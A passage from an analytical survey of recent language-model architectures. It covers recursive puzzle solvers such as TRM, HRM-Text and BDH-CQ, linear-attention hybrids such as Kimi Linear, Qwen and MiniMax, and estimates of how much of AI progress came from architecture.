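Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps a current answer and working notes. In each pass, a single two-layer network runs three rounds, each time revising the notes six times and then the answer once. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3 and 5.0. The TRM paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

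Her experiments on very hard Sudokus show which changes mattered there:

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4 |
| Separate fast and slow networks | 82.4 |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Attention instead of an MLP across the grid | 74.7 |
| Gradients through only the last two steps, as in HRM | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

To save memory, HRM calculates gradients through only the last two of its six module runs. Restoring that shortcut in TRM, with the same network, removed nearly all of its lead over HRM on Sudoku, so most of that lead came from the training method. Removing attention helped TRM on the small Sudoku grids, but reduced its score from 44.6 to 29.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 85.3 per cent to zero on large mazes.

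TRM also uses HRM's puzzle labels and takes a vote over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that the released model's accuracy collapses without the correct label.

Repeating the same layers may still help. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes the gains of this family of models to recurrence and strong nonlinear layers, and finds that the more elaborate designs contribute little. Its own model scored 53.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt per puzzle. But that model is a Universal Transformer, an older design that applies one transformer block repeatedly, so its score is weak evidence for replacing transformers.

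A stronger challenge to the architectural explanation came in September 2026. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a standard transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data. By the company's own measurement, it solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles within two attempts. Like HRM and TRM, the model was trained on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles. Training and evaluation together took a little over four hours on one H100, whereas TRM's ARC experiments took around three days on four H100s.

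Cognizant adapted the transformer's inputs and training to the puzzles. Each cell's input includes its row and column, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the grid from a string of tokens. The model sees one worked example before the new grid, and it learns to predict four tokens at a time, which raised the score from about 70 to 76 per cent. To solve a puzzle, it proposes answers to several transformed versions of it. Simple rules discard candidates that break a pattern shared by all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size, and the model ranks the rest by the probability it assigns them.

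This result makes it hard to argue that HRM's score on the public puzzles required something a transformer lacks. It doesn't show that recursion is useless, because the systems differ in size, input format and method of choosing answers. A recursive network trained with Cognizant's recipe might do better still.

### HRM-Text: where a matched transformer exists

In 2026, Sapient applied its design to language with a 1-billion-parameter model whose two modules are each a 16-layer transformer. The Indian Express (2026) nevertheless described the HRM architecture as a "fundamental departure" from transformer-based models. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model cost about $1,500 to train and competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much computing.

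HRM-Text differs from those open models in much more than architecture. It trains only on questions or instructions paired with responses, never on raw text. Some of those responses come from earlier reasoning models, and the $1,500 excludes the cost of training them. The loss covers only the response, and prompt tokens can attend to later prompt tokens as well as earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues did, however, train transformers on the same data with the same amount of computation. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (harder mathematics problems).

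| Architecture | Loss | Attention within the prompt | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Whole text | Earlier tokens | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer | Response only | Earlier tokens | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| Transformer | Response only | Both directions | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM | Whole text | Earlier tokens | 43.7 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| HRM | Response only | Both directions | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

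This is much better evidence for the architecture than the original ARC result. With the new loss and attention in place, switching from the transformer to HRM adds 7.6 points on MMLU, 9.5 on GSM8K and 7.8 on MATH. Adding the new loss and attention to the transformer raises its scores on the same tests by 12.6, 26.7 and 12.9 points. Without those changes, switching to HRM adds only 3.1 points on MMLU but 17.8 on GSM8K. The architecture therefore accounts for between a sixth and a half of the total gain, depending on the test and the order in which the changes are made.

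Part of that gain may come from computation per token, since HRM-Text uses about four times as much as a transformer of the same size. The training budgets were matched by training the small transformer on 170 billion tokens and HRM-Text on 60 billion, many of them repeats in both cases. Transformers with 3 billion parameters are therefore a useful second baseline. The better of them scored 56.7 on MMLU, which narrows HRM-Text's lead to 4 points. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, HRM-Text scored 82.2 and another design that reuses its own layers scored 79.9. HRM-Text's lower training cost also doesn't make it cheaper to run than a transformer of the same size.

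The developers made all these measurements themselves, on public benchmarks. They checked whether test questions in the training data had inflated the scores and found only a small possible effect, on DROP. Their HRM models have at most 1 billion parameters. Guan Wang, Sapient's chief executive, says HRM-Text isn't yet a replacement for ChatGPT.

### BDH-CQ: a cheap result without a matched transformer

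Pathway (2026), a company in Palo Alto, uses the term "Post-Transformer" for its architecture, called Dragon Hatchling or BDH. BDH combines linear attention with very large vectors of positive activations. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, extend it into a puzzle solver with 150 million parameters. The model reads the examples one after another and stores what it finds in a recurrent memory $S$. It then works on the new grid in a separate workspace $H$:

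$$S_t = U_\theta(S_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_{r+1} = F_\theta(H_r, S_K)$$

Here $D_t$ is the $t$-th example, $K$ is the number of examples, and $r$ counts the rounds of work before the model outputs an answer. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so this isn't test-time training.

BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles, or 29.5 per cent, within two attempts. That is lower than HRM's score, but the task was harder. Engdahl and colleagues kept the evaluation puzzles' examples out of training, so BDH-CQ had to work out each new puzzle's rule from that puzzle's examples alone. The most comparable transformer result from the earlier experiments is 18.3 per cent, which Akyürek and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored before test-time training, though its training data and answer selection were different.

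The model learns unevenly from examples. In specially constructed puzzles, it sorted up to five coloured bars almost without error, but got only 1 of 24 outputs right with eight. It rotated a small pattern and moved it to a marked spot in all 72 tests, but never managed to swap two colours and then move the pattern.

Two of the paper's co-authors, one from the Polish project Bielik AI and one from New York University, acted as auditors and reproduced the overall score without access to the weights. In Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, says he also replicated the result. These checks support the score, but they can't show what caused it.

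The main claim is BDH-CQ's low cost, which Engdahl and colleagues calculate at $0.0007 per puzzle and compare with entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The low-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2 per cent at 57 times that cost, or about 11 times after a later price cut. But the BDH-CQ figure is the cost of renting hardware, while Luna's is a commercial price, and Pathway points out that its model specialises in such puzzles while its rivals are general-purpose. The paper also gives a cost of $0.00265 for a setting that solved the same number of puzzles, 118. At that cost, the advantage over Luna's reduced price would be about threefold.

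There is no comparison with a 150-million-parameter transformer trained on the same data, and outsiders would find it difficult to make one because the exact update rules and training recipe are proprietary. Cognizant's 76 per cent can't serve as that comparison, because its transformer trained on the evaluation puzzles' examples. Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments show transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but they give no data.

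### Controls for a claim about architecture

To credit a better result to a new architecture, researchers have to train it and a transformer on the same data. For ARC, this means that either both models train on the evaluation puzzles' examples or neither does. A difference on this point alone makes HRM and BDH-CQ hard to compare. The transformer also needs the best available loss and input format, because changing these improved the baseline in HRM-Text.

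A fair comparison must give both networks the same amount of computation. Matching their parameter counts doesn't ensure this, because a network can reuse its layers. Neri and colleagues added an intermediate state to HRM without adding parameters, but the fast module's layers then ran 24 times per pass instead of four. Even with the extra computation, the variants showed no consistent advantage. However, the training budget was so small that every version solved almost no puzzles, so the results don't settle whether the added state helps. A useful test therefore needs a baseline that works, and Neri and colleagues also recommend several training runs from different random starts.

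A fair comparison of architectures must also use the same inference procedure for each model, including the number of attempts, the transformed copies of the input, the voting and any program that filters the answers. Otherwise, gains from choosing better among candidate answers can be mistaken for gains from a better network.

HRM and TRM need to be compared at more than one scale. TRM's single shared network beat HRM's two networks on puzzles at 7 million parameters. In Sapient's language experiments, a TRM with 1 billion parameters and fewer repetitions was unstable in training and scored 67.6 per cent on GSM8K, while HRM scored 84.5 per cent. At 0.6 billion parameters, with the repetitions restored, the two scored almost the same, though TRM used twice as much computation.

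## Recurrent layers in large released language models

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran the kind of controlled comparison that most claims for new architectures lack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters and a full-attention version of it on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Three of every four attention layers in the hybrid gave way to delta-rule layers, which are close relatives of TTT-Linear. (Both versions are mixtures of experts, a common design that splits an MLP layer into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. About 3 billion of the 48 billion parameters are active at a time.)

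### A separate forgetting rate for each part of the key

Moonshot's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is a modified Gated DeltaNet. To forget old contents, Gated DeltaNet shrinks its whole memory matrix by a single factor at each token, while KDA has a separate factor for each entry of the key. With keys and values as columns, *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives an update equivalent to

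$$W_t = W_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - W_{t-1}D_t\,k_t\big)\,k_t^\top$$

$D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of factors between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ is the write strength. The update reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the factors are equal, and to DeltaNet if they all equal 1.

Suppose the memory holds $v_1$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and $v_2$ under $(0, 1)$, and the factors are 0.99 and 0.5 for ten tokens in a row. If the layer writes nothing new, about 90 per cent of $v_1$ remains but only 0.1 per cent of $v_2$. Gated DeltaNet would have to shrink both by the same proportion.

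Zhang and colleagues first tested the layer in tiny two-layer models on three artificial tasks: repeating a random string backwards, recalling the values paired with given keys, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks. KDA was the most accurate at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which fades old contents but never subtracts what the memory already predicts, failed all three tasks. In Hu's experiments on *War and Peace*, this subtraction had improved perplexity by only about 3 per cent. The results are compatible, since a model can predict most of a novel without exact recall. Mamba-2 also differs from KDA in other ways, so the missing subtraction may not be the only reason it failed.

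### The comparison at 48 billion parameters

The full-attention model uses multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention that caches the keys and values in compressed form. A third model combined full attention with Gated DeltaNet. All three had the same size, data and training recipe. These are some of the percentage scores in *Kimi Linear*:

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
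|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did better than full attention on most tests, but the paper's tables contradict the abstract's claim of a sizeable lead "across all evaluated tasks". Full attention was ahead on three of the eight long-context scores, and the two models tied on a set of harder mathematics problems. A hybrid that cost less would be attractive even if it only matched full attention.

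Kimi Linear's long-context lead also depends on how it handles word order. Attention does not account for word order by itself, so transformers normally add position information to the queries and keys. Kimi Linear omits this information from its attention layers and relies on the KDA layers to track order. When Zhang and colleagues put the usual position information back, the hybrid's long-context average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below full attention. The switch to KDA layers therefore improved long-context performance only by making it possible to remove position information from the attention layers.

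The team chose the ratio of three KDA layers to one attention layer by training smaller models:

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Models with a ratio of 1 predict text almost exactly as well as those with a ratio of 3, so Moonshot chose between them based on the computing resources each requires. The experiment provides little evidence about recall over long distances, because it measured average perplexity and Moonshot pre-trained its models on contexts of only 4,096 tokens.

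Kimi Linear saves only a modest amount of training computation. Across five model sizes, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much to reach the same loss. The fitted curves imply that this advantage shrinks slightly as training runs grow, from roughly 1.18 to 1.14 over the range tested. Moonshot tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for Kimi Linear, so the comparison may understate how well Kimi Linear can perform.

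The savings are much larger when the model is in use. Only a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache, so the KV cache shrinks by up to 75 per cent. With a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 11.48 for full attention, a sixfold difference. Much of that difference comes from serving many requests together, because smaller caches let the same chips handle more requests at once. With a single request, Kimi Linear was 2.2 times as fast. The two models took about the same time to process prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

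### From 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. According to SGLang, a software project for running such models, K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and handles a million tokens of context.

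K3 shows that a developer can train a mostly recurrent model at a larger scale than any earlier open model. We can't tell from K3 whether KDA made the model better, because Moonshot didn't publish an otherwise identical model with full attention and also changed the design of the experts.

Other developers have adopted the layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that combines KDA with full attention, which Yandex trained from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens. Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese GLM series, as a KDA hybrid. A team that spends its training budget on a competitor's layer presumably expects it to work outside the competitor's laboratory. Such adoption is weaker evidence than a published comparison but harder to dismiss than a benchmark table.

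### Forty-eight of 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba's Qwen team released a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, Qwen3-Next, in 2025, and its successors kept the hybrid design. In MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, the code for Qwen3.5 reuses parts of Qwen3-Next and uses full attention in layers at a fixed interval and linear attention in all the others.

Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* (2026) reports that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen's current 27-billion-parameter release are Gated DeltaNet layers. Qwen's model card confirms this, listing 16 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer.

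Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, tested whether running some of the model's middle layers several times per token would make it smarter without retraining, and found that it didn't. The recurrent layers complicated the test because a Gated DeltaNet layer changes its memory every time it runs. Three passes over one token would have updated the memory three times, so Digisensus had to save the memory beforehand and restore it before each extra pass.

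Based on the dimensions on the model card, each Gated DeltaNet layer holds 48 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, or about 786,000 numbers at any length of text. Each attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it exceeds that total after 384 tokens. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens, the 16 attention layers store about 8.6 billion numbers, while the 48 recurrent layers together store about 38 million. If all 64 layers used the same attention, they would store about 34 billion.

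The model card compares Qwen3.8-27B with other finished models but not with an otherwise identical transformer. Its scores therefore show that a model with mostly recurrent layers can be good at programming and office tasks, but not what those layers contributed. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Qwen3.6-27B scored 13.3 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 per cent. Better training is a more likely explanation for the improvement than a new kind of layer, since Qwen says the new model builds on Qwen3.5's architecture.

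Some developers reduce the compute and memory that attention needs without using the delta rule. NVIDIA's Nemotron hybrids combine attention with Mamba layers. Google's Gemma 3 uses five layers of sliding-window attention for every layer of full attention and has no recurrent memory.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried linear attention at scale before Moonshot did and then gave it up. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes its model from January 2025, which used full attention in every eighth layer. The other layers used lightning attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule's correction. Later that year, MiniMax released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers.

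Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information, such as finding a person's employer in one passage and that employer's address in another. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses.

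Yandex's report supports the worry about measurement. It found that loss on held-out text, the usual measure in architecture research, poorly predicted how models would rank on practical tests. Moonshot chose Kimi Linear's ratio largely by such a measure, although it later tested the full-size model on long documents.

Haohai Sun's other reasons are about engineering. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention, which matters because companies save money by storing numbers at low precision. It also has to work with prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text. Software can cut off a KV cache where two texts diverge, but a recurrent state mixes all the earlier text together, so the software has to save copies of the state along the way. A third difficulty is speculative decoding, in which the model checks several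 guessed tokens at once and discards the wrong ones. He thinks all these problems can be solved.

MiniMax published numbers only for a different alternative. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a hybrid that uses sliding windows in some layers:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, finding several facts, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
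| RULER, finding several facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, listing common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a grammar book in the prompt, first direction | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| The same, opposite direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The damage would not have shown up in the short tests. But these hybrids began as full-attention models and switched to windowed attention partway through pre-training. Haohai Sun argues that attention patterns for retrieving earlier text form early and barely change afterwards, so the results may apply more to converting a model than to building a hybrid from the start. MiniMax reported that linear attention was worse at multi-hop reasoning but did not say by how much.

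Moonshot's and MiniMax's conclusions conflict less than they seem to. MiniMax gave up an older type of recurrent layer that couldn't correct entries in its memory, and it used seven of these layers for each full-attention layer. In Moonshot's experiments, that ratio also did worse than three to one. Moonshot's matched comparison used models with 3 billion active parameters, while MiniMax warned that problems appear only in larger models. K3 is much larger, but it has no matched baseline.

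tscholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected at the time to readers who took the post as proof that efficient attention was dead. His own team builds hybrids, so he has a stake in the question, but the post supports him. Haohai Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on such methods and expected their benefits to grow as contexts lengthen. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention, which compares each token with a selection of earlier ones.

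Haohai Sun also thinks nobody would bother with linear or sparse attention if compute were unlimited, since he believes no model has yet pushed full attention to its limit. He calls the whole field a race to save compute. The developers of these hybrids mostly make the same case, promising longer contexts with less compute. None of the comparisons above identifies a task that full attention cannot learn.

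### Why some layers keep every token

Apart from M2, the models above all combine cheap layers with a smaller number that can look back over the whole context:

| Model | Cheaper layers | Layers that can reach the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 7 of every 8: linear attention | 1 of every 8: full attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | None | All 62: full attention |
| Gemma 3 | 5 of every 6: sliding window | 1 of every 6: full attention |
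| Qwen3.8-27B | 48: Gated DeltaNet | 16: full attention |
| Kimi K3 | 69: KDA | 24: full attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69: KDA | 24: sparse attention |

*Kimi Linear* says some full-attention layers are needed for retrieval from long texts, which it calls the main bottleneck for purely linear attention. The direct evidence is mixed. Perplexity worsened when Moonshot reduced the full-attention layers to one in 16, but that test used short contexts. MiniMax's window experiments tested long contexts but not recurrent layers. The clearest support is still the smaller DeltaNet experiment, in which two full-attention layers closed the gap with the transformer in extracting facts. Qwen's model card gives no reason or comparison for its ratio.

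Keeping a quarter of the attention layers also means that the cache can't shrink by more than three quarters, and it still grows with every token. At long contexts, the remaining attention layers account for most of the memory, as in Qwen3.8-27B, so developers have started to make them more efficient as well. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot kept all 69 KDA layers and changed the other 24 to sparse attention. Raschka explains that a learned indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the positions it doesn't pick remain available for later tokens. Vultr, a cloud provider, describes a similar combination of Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters.

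Sparse attention makes far fewer comparisons than full attention, but it doesn't compress the past into a fixed-size state. Models that use it therefore still keep a record of individual tokens that they can access later.

### How much test-time training is in released models

Like DeltaNet, the recurrent layers in the Qwen and Kimi models are TTT layers with a linear memory. *Kimi Linear* presents the delta rule as gradient descent and forgetting as weight decay, a standard training technique that steadily shrinks the weights. In this weak sense, people already use test-time training whenever they send a prompt to Qwen3.8-27B or Kimi K3.

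These layers do test-time training only in a weak sense, because they use KV binding to train only a set of plain matrices, which are reset for each new text. Liu and colleagues showed that such layers belong to the linear attention family, and their result applies here without the complications of deeper memories.

No large released language model is known to use the more ambitious versions of test-time training, such as the memories in TTT-MLP, Titans and LaCT or the updates on next-token loss in TTT-E2E. The two experiments above 10 billion parameters, with LaCT in a video generator and In-Place TTT in Qwen3-14B, started from existing transformers, so neither is comparable to training a large language model around the method from scratch.

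All of this comes from models whose developers publish the weights or a technical report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the layer designs of their leading closed models, which may use full attention throughout, a hybrid like Kimi K3, or an unpublished design. Price and speed are poor clues to the layer design, because sliding windows, sparse attention and better software can all make long prompts cheaper and faster to process. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models mix sliding-window layers with full attention, but its flagship may use a different design.

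## How much of AI progress has come from architecture

In Moonshot's comparison, a full-attention model needed about 1.16 times as much training computation as Kimi Linear to reach the same loss. Researchers call such a ratio a compute-equivalent gain. We can use it to compare the benefit of a new layer with that of more training computation, or to estimate how much of the past decade's progress came from changes in architecture. The move from recurrent networks to transformers stands out in these estimates, though the estimate of its size comes from experiments with very small models.

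### Reading a saving off two curves

To compare two architectures, researchers train both on the same data at several sizes. They count training computation $C$ in arithmetic operations, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. For each budget they keep the lowest loss, and then fit a curve:

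$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly it falls as computation increases. To measure how much computation one architecture saves over another, researchers pick a loss and divide the computation the second needs to reach it by the computation the first needs. Because the exponents are small, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. With $\alpha = 0.05$, cutting the reducible loss by 2 per cent takes 50 per cent more computation.

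If both architectures have the same exponent, the better one reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. Suppose that factor is three, and developers increase their training computation fivefold each year. They would get the same improvement from larger runs in $\ln 3 / \ln 5 = 0.68$ years, or about 8 months. By the same calculation, Kimi Linear's saving in training computation is equivalent to about five weeks of this growth.

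If the exponents differ, the saving changes with scale. Say two architectures perform equally at some amount of computation $C_0$, and beyond it the reducible loss of the old one falls as $C^{-0.05}$ and that of the new one as $C^{-0.055}$. The saving is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_0}\right)^{\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}} - 1} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_0}\right)^{0.1}$$

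At a million times $C_0$, the saving is a factor of 4, equal to about 10 months of growth in computing. At a billion times $C_0$, it is a factor of 8, or about 15 months. A researcher who tested both near $C_0$ would have seen no difference.

None of the recent replacements for attention has shown a saving that grows like this. Kimi Linear's fitted curves imply a saving that slowly shrinks, and TTT-E2E's lead over full attention shrank before levelling off.

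### Recurrent networks against transformers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the transformer's loss falls as a power of training computation, with an exponent of about 0.050. They also trained LSTMs on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens. Details of the transformer's design hardly affected the loss. For example, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly if the parameter count stayed the same.

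That comparison matched parameters and not computation, so it doesn't yield a saving. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured one directly. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which lack four refinements that became standard after 2017. All were tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each family and fitted a curve to each:

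| Network | Exponent of the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

(These exponents aren't comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050, which describes the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part.)

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5, which takes larger models. Based on the fitted exponents, its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's training computation.

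The refinements since 2017 contributed much less. Tested one at a time, a newer activation function cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and moving the normalisation step by 1.87. Based on these separate tests, all the changes between the retro and the modern transformer should have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. Removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates that part's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. The 1.33 figure also depends on the method, since using individual training curves instead of fitted ones gives 2.7.

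Gundlach and colleagues describe these refinements as scale-invariant, which is nearly right. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, a million times more computation would multiply the saving from these refinements by about 1.9, compared with about 200 for the saving from switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer.

### Other architectures, and the case of images

The gap between LSTMs and transformers doesn't mean that every pair of architectures scales differently, or that the transformer always scales best. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including transformers, mixtures of experts, convolutional networks, and Performers, which use a form of linear attention, and found that the best design can change with scale. A ranking at one size is therefore weak evidence about the ranking at another, even when every model received the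 same treatment.

Image recognition is the clearest case of a supposed architectural advantage disappearing. Convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across an image, dominated the field until transformers overtook them around 2020. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks couldn't compete on very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* by training a family of convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a collection of labelled images. Their training budgets ran from 400 to 110,000 hours on a TPU core, and the loss fell along a power law as the budget grew. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard test, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4 per cent accuracy.

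An earlier paper, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), helps to explain how the belief arose. Vision transformers came with new training procedures, so comparisons between whole systems mixed the effects of architecture and training. The paper describes modernising an ordinary convolutional network step by step, with design choices borrowed from transformers but no attention. The resulting network competed well with transformers in accuracy and scaling.

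In vision, an apparent architectural advantage came largely from how people trained the networks. The transformer's advantage in text may be real, though, because recurrent networks have to compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, while a convolutional network has the whole image available. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments may still overstate that advantage, because they used a plain LSTM rather than a modernised version such as xLSTM, which might scale better.

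### From small experiments to a decade of progress

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress don't come from experiments. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token becomes more effective every year:

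$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $Y$ the year of publication, and $Y_0$ the reference year. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in computing contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

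This method estimates the rate of progress but doesn't identify its cause. The preferred version of the model gives every architecture the same scaling exponents, so a new architecture can only reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with different or changing exponents, and these fitted the data almost as well. The data are therefore compatible with either a steady stream of improvements or the discovery of the transformer, whose advantage grew as researchers trained larger models.

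Gundlach and colleagues show how easily larger scale can be mistaken for better algorithms. If a company built the same kind of transformer every year, only larger, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, to find out how much of the historical gain the second story could explain. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold saving counts half as much as a hundredfold one.

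| Change | Extrapolated saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division of computing between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixtures of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total of about 22,000, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The second row reflects a 2022 finding that developers following Kaplan and colleagues' advice were making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Correcting this did not involve a change of architecture.

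On these numbers, one architectural change accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress that the researchers could reconstruct, and other architectural changes account for little. But mixtures of experts may have contributed more than these numbers suggest. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold saving for mixtures of experts from earlier studies and treated it as constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a sevenfold saving at $10^{22}$ operations and another of a twentyfold saving at $10^{20}$, both growing with scale. The two estimates are inconsistent, but either would make the architectural share larger.

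The study's weakness is how far its conclusion extends beyond its experiments. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study is "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues report that the total saving is sensitive to the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents. If that difference were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations, the total saving would be between 485 and 35,860 times. If the curves didn't have to pass through that point, the range would be 17 to 2.16 million times.

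The first of these ranges is less alarming when converted into time. With computing growing fivefold a year, a 485-fold saving equals 3.8 years of growth and a 35,860-fold saving equals 6.5. The 352-fold saving from the transformer alone equals about 3.6 years. This is a rough estimate of how much an architecture can change when a level of AI arrives, and it assumes that developers would have scaled up LSTMs just as fast. They probably couldn't have, because an LSTM has to process its tokens in order and can't keep as many chips busy. Counting operations leaves out this advantage of the transformer.

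Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the method behind the 2024 estimate treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as 9 times slower. Ho still thinks total progress is now faster than his paper found. Including training done after the pre-training stage, he puts it at about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Architecture can't explain a rate like that, since the architectures of leading models look so similar from year to year. He suspects that better data explain much of it.

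### Better data or better models

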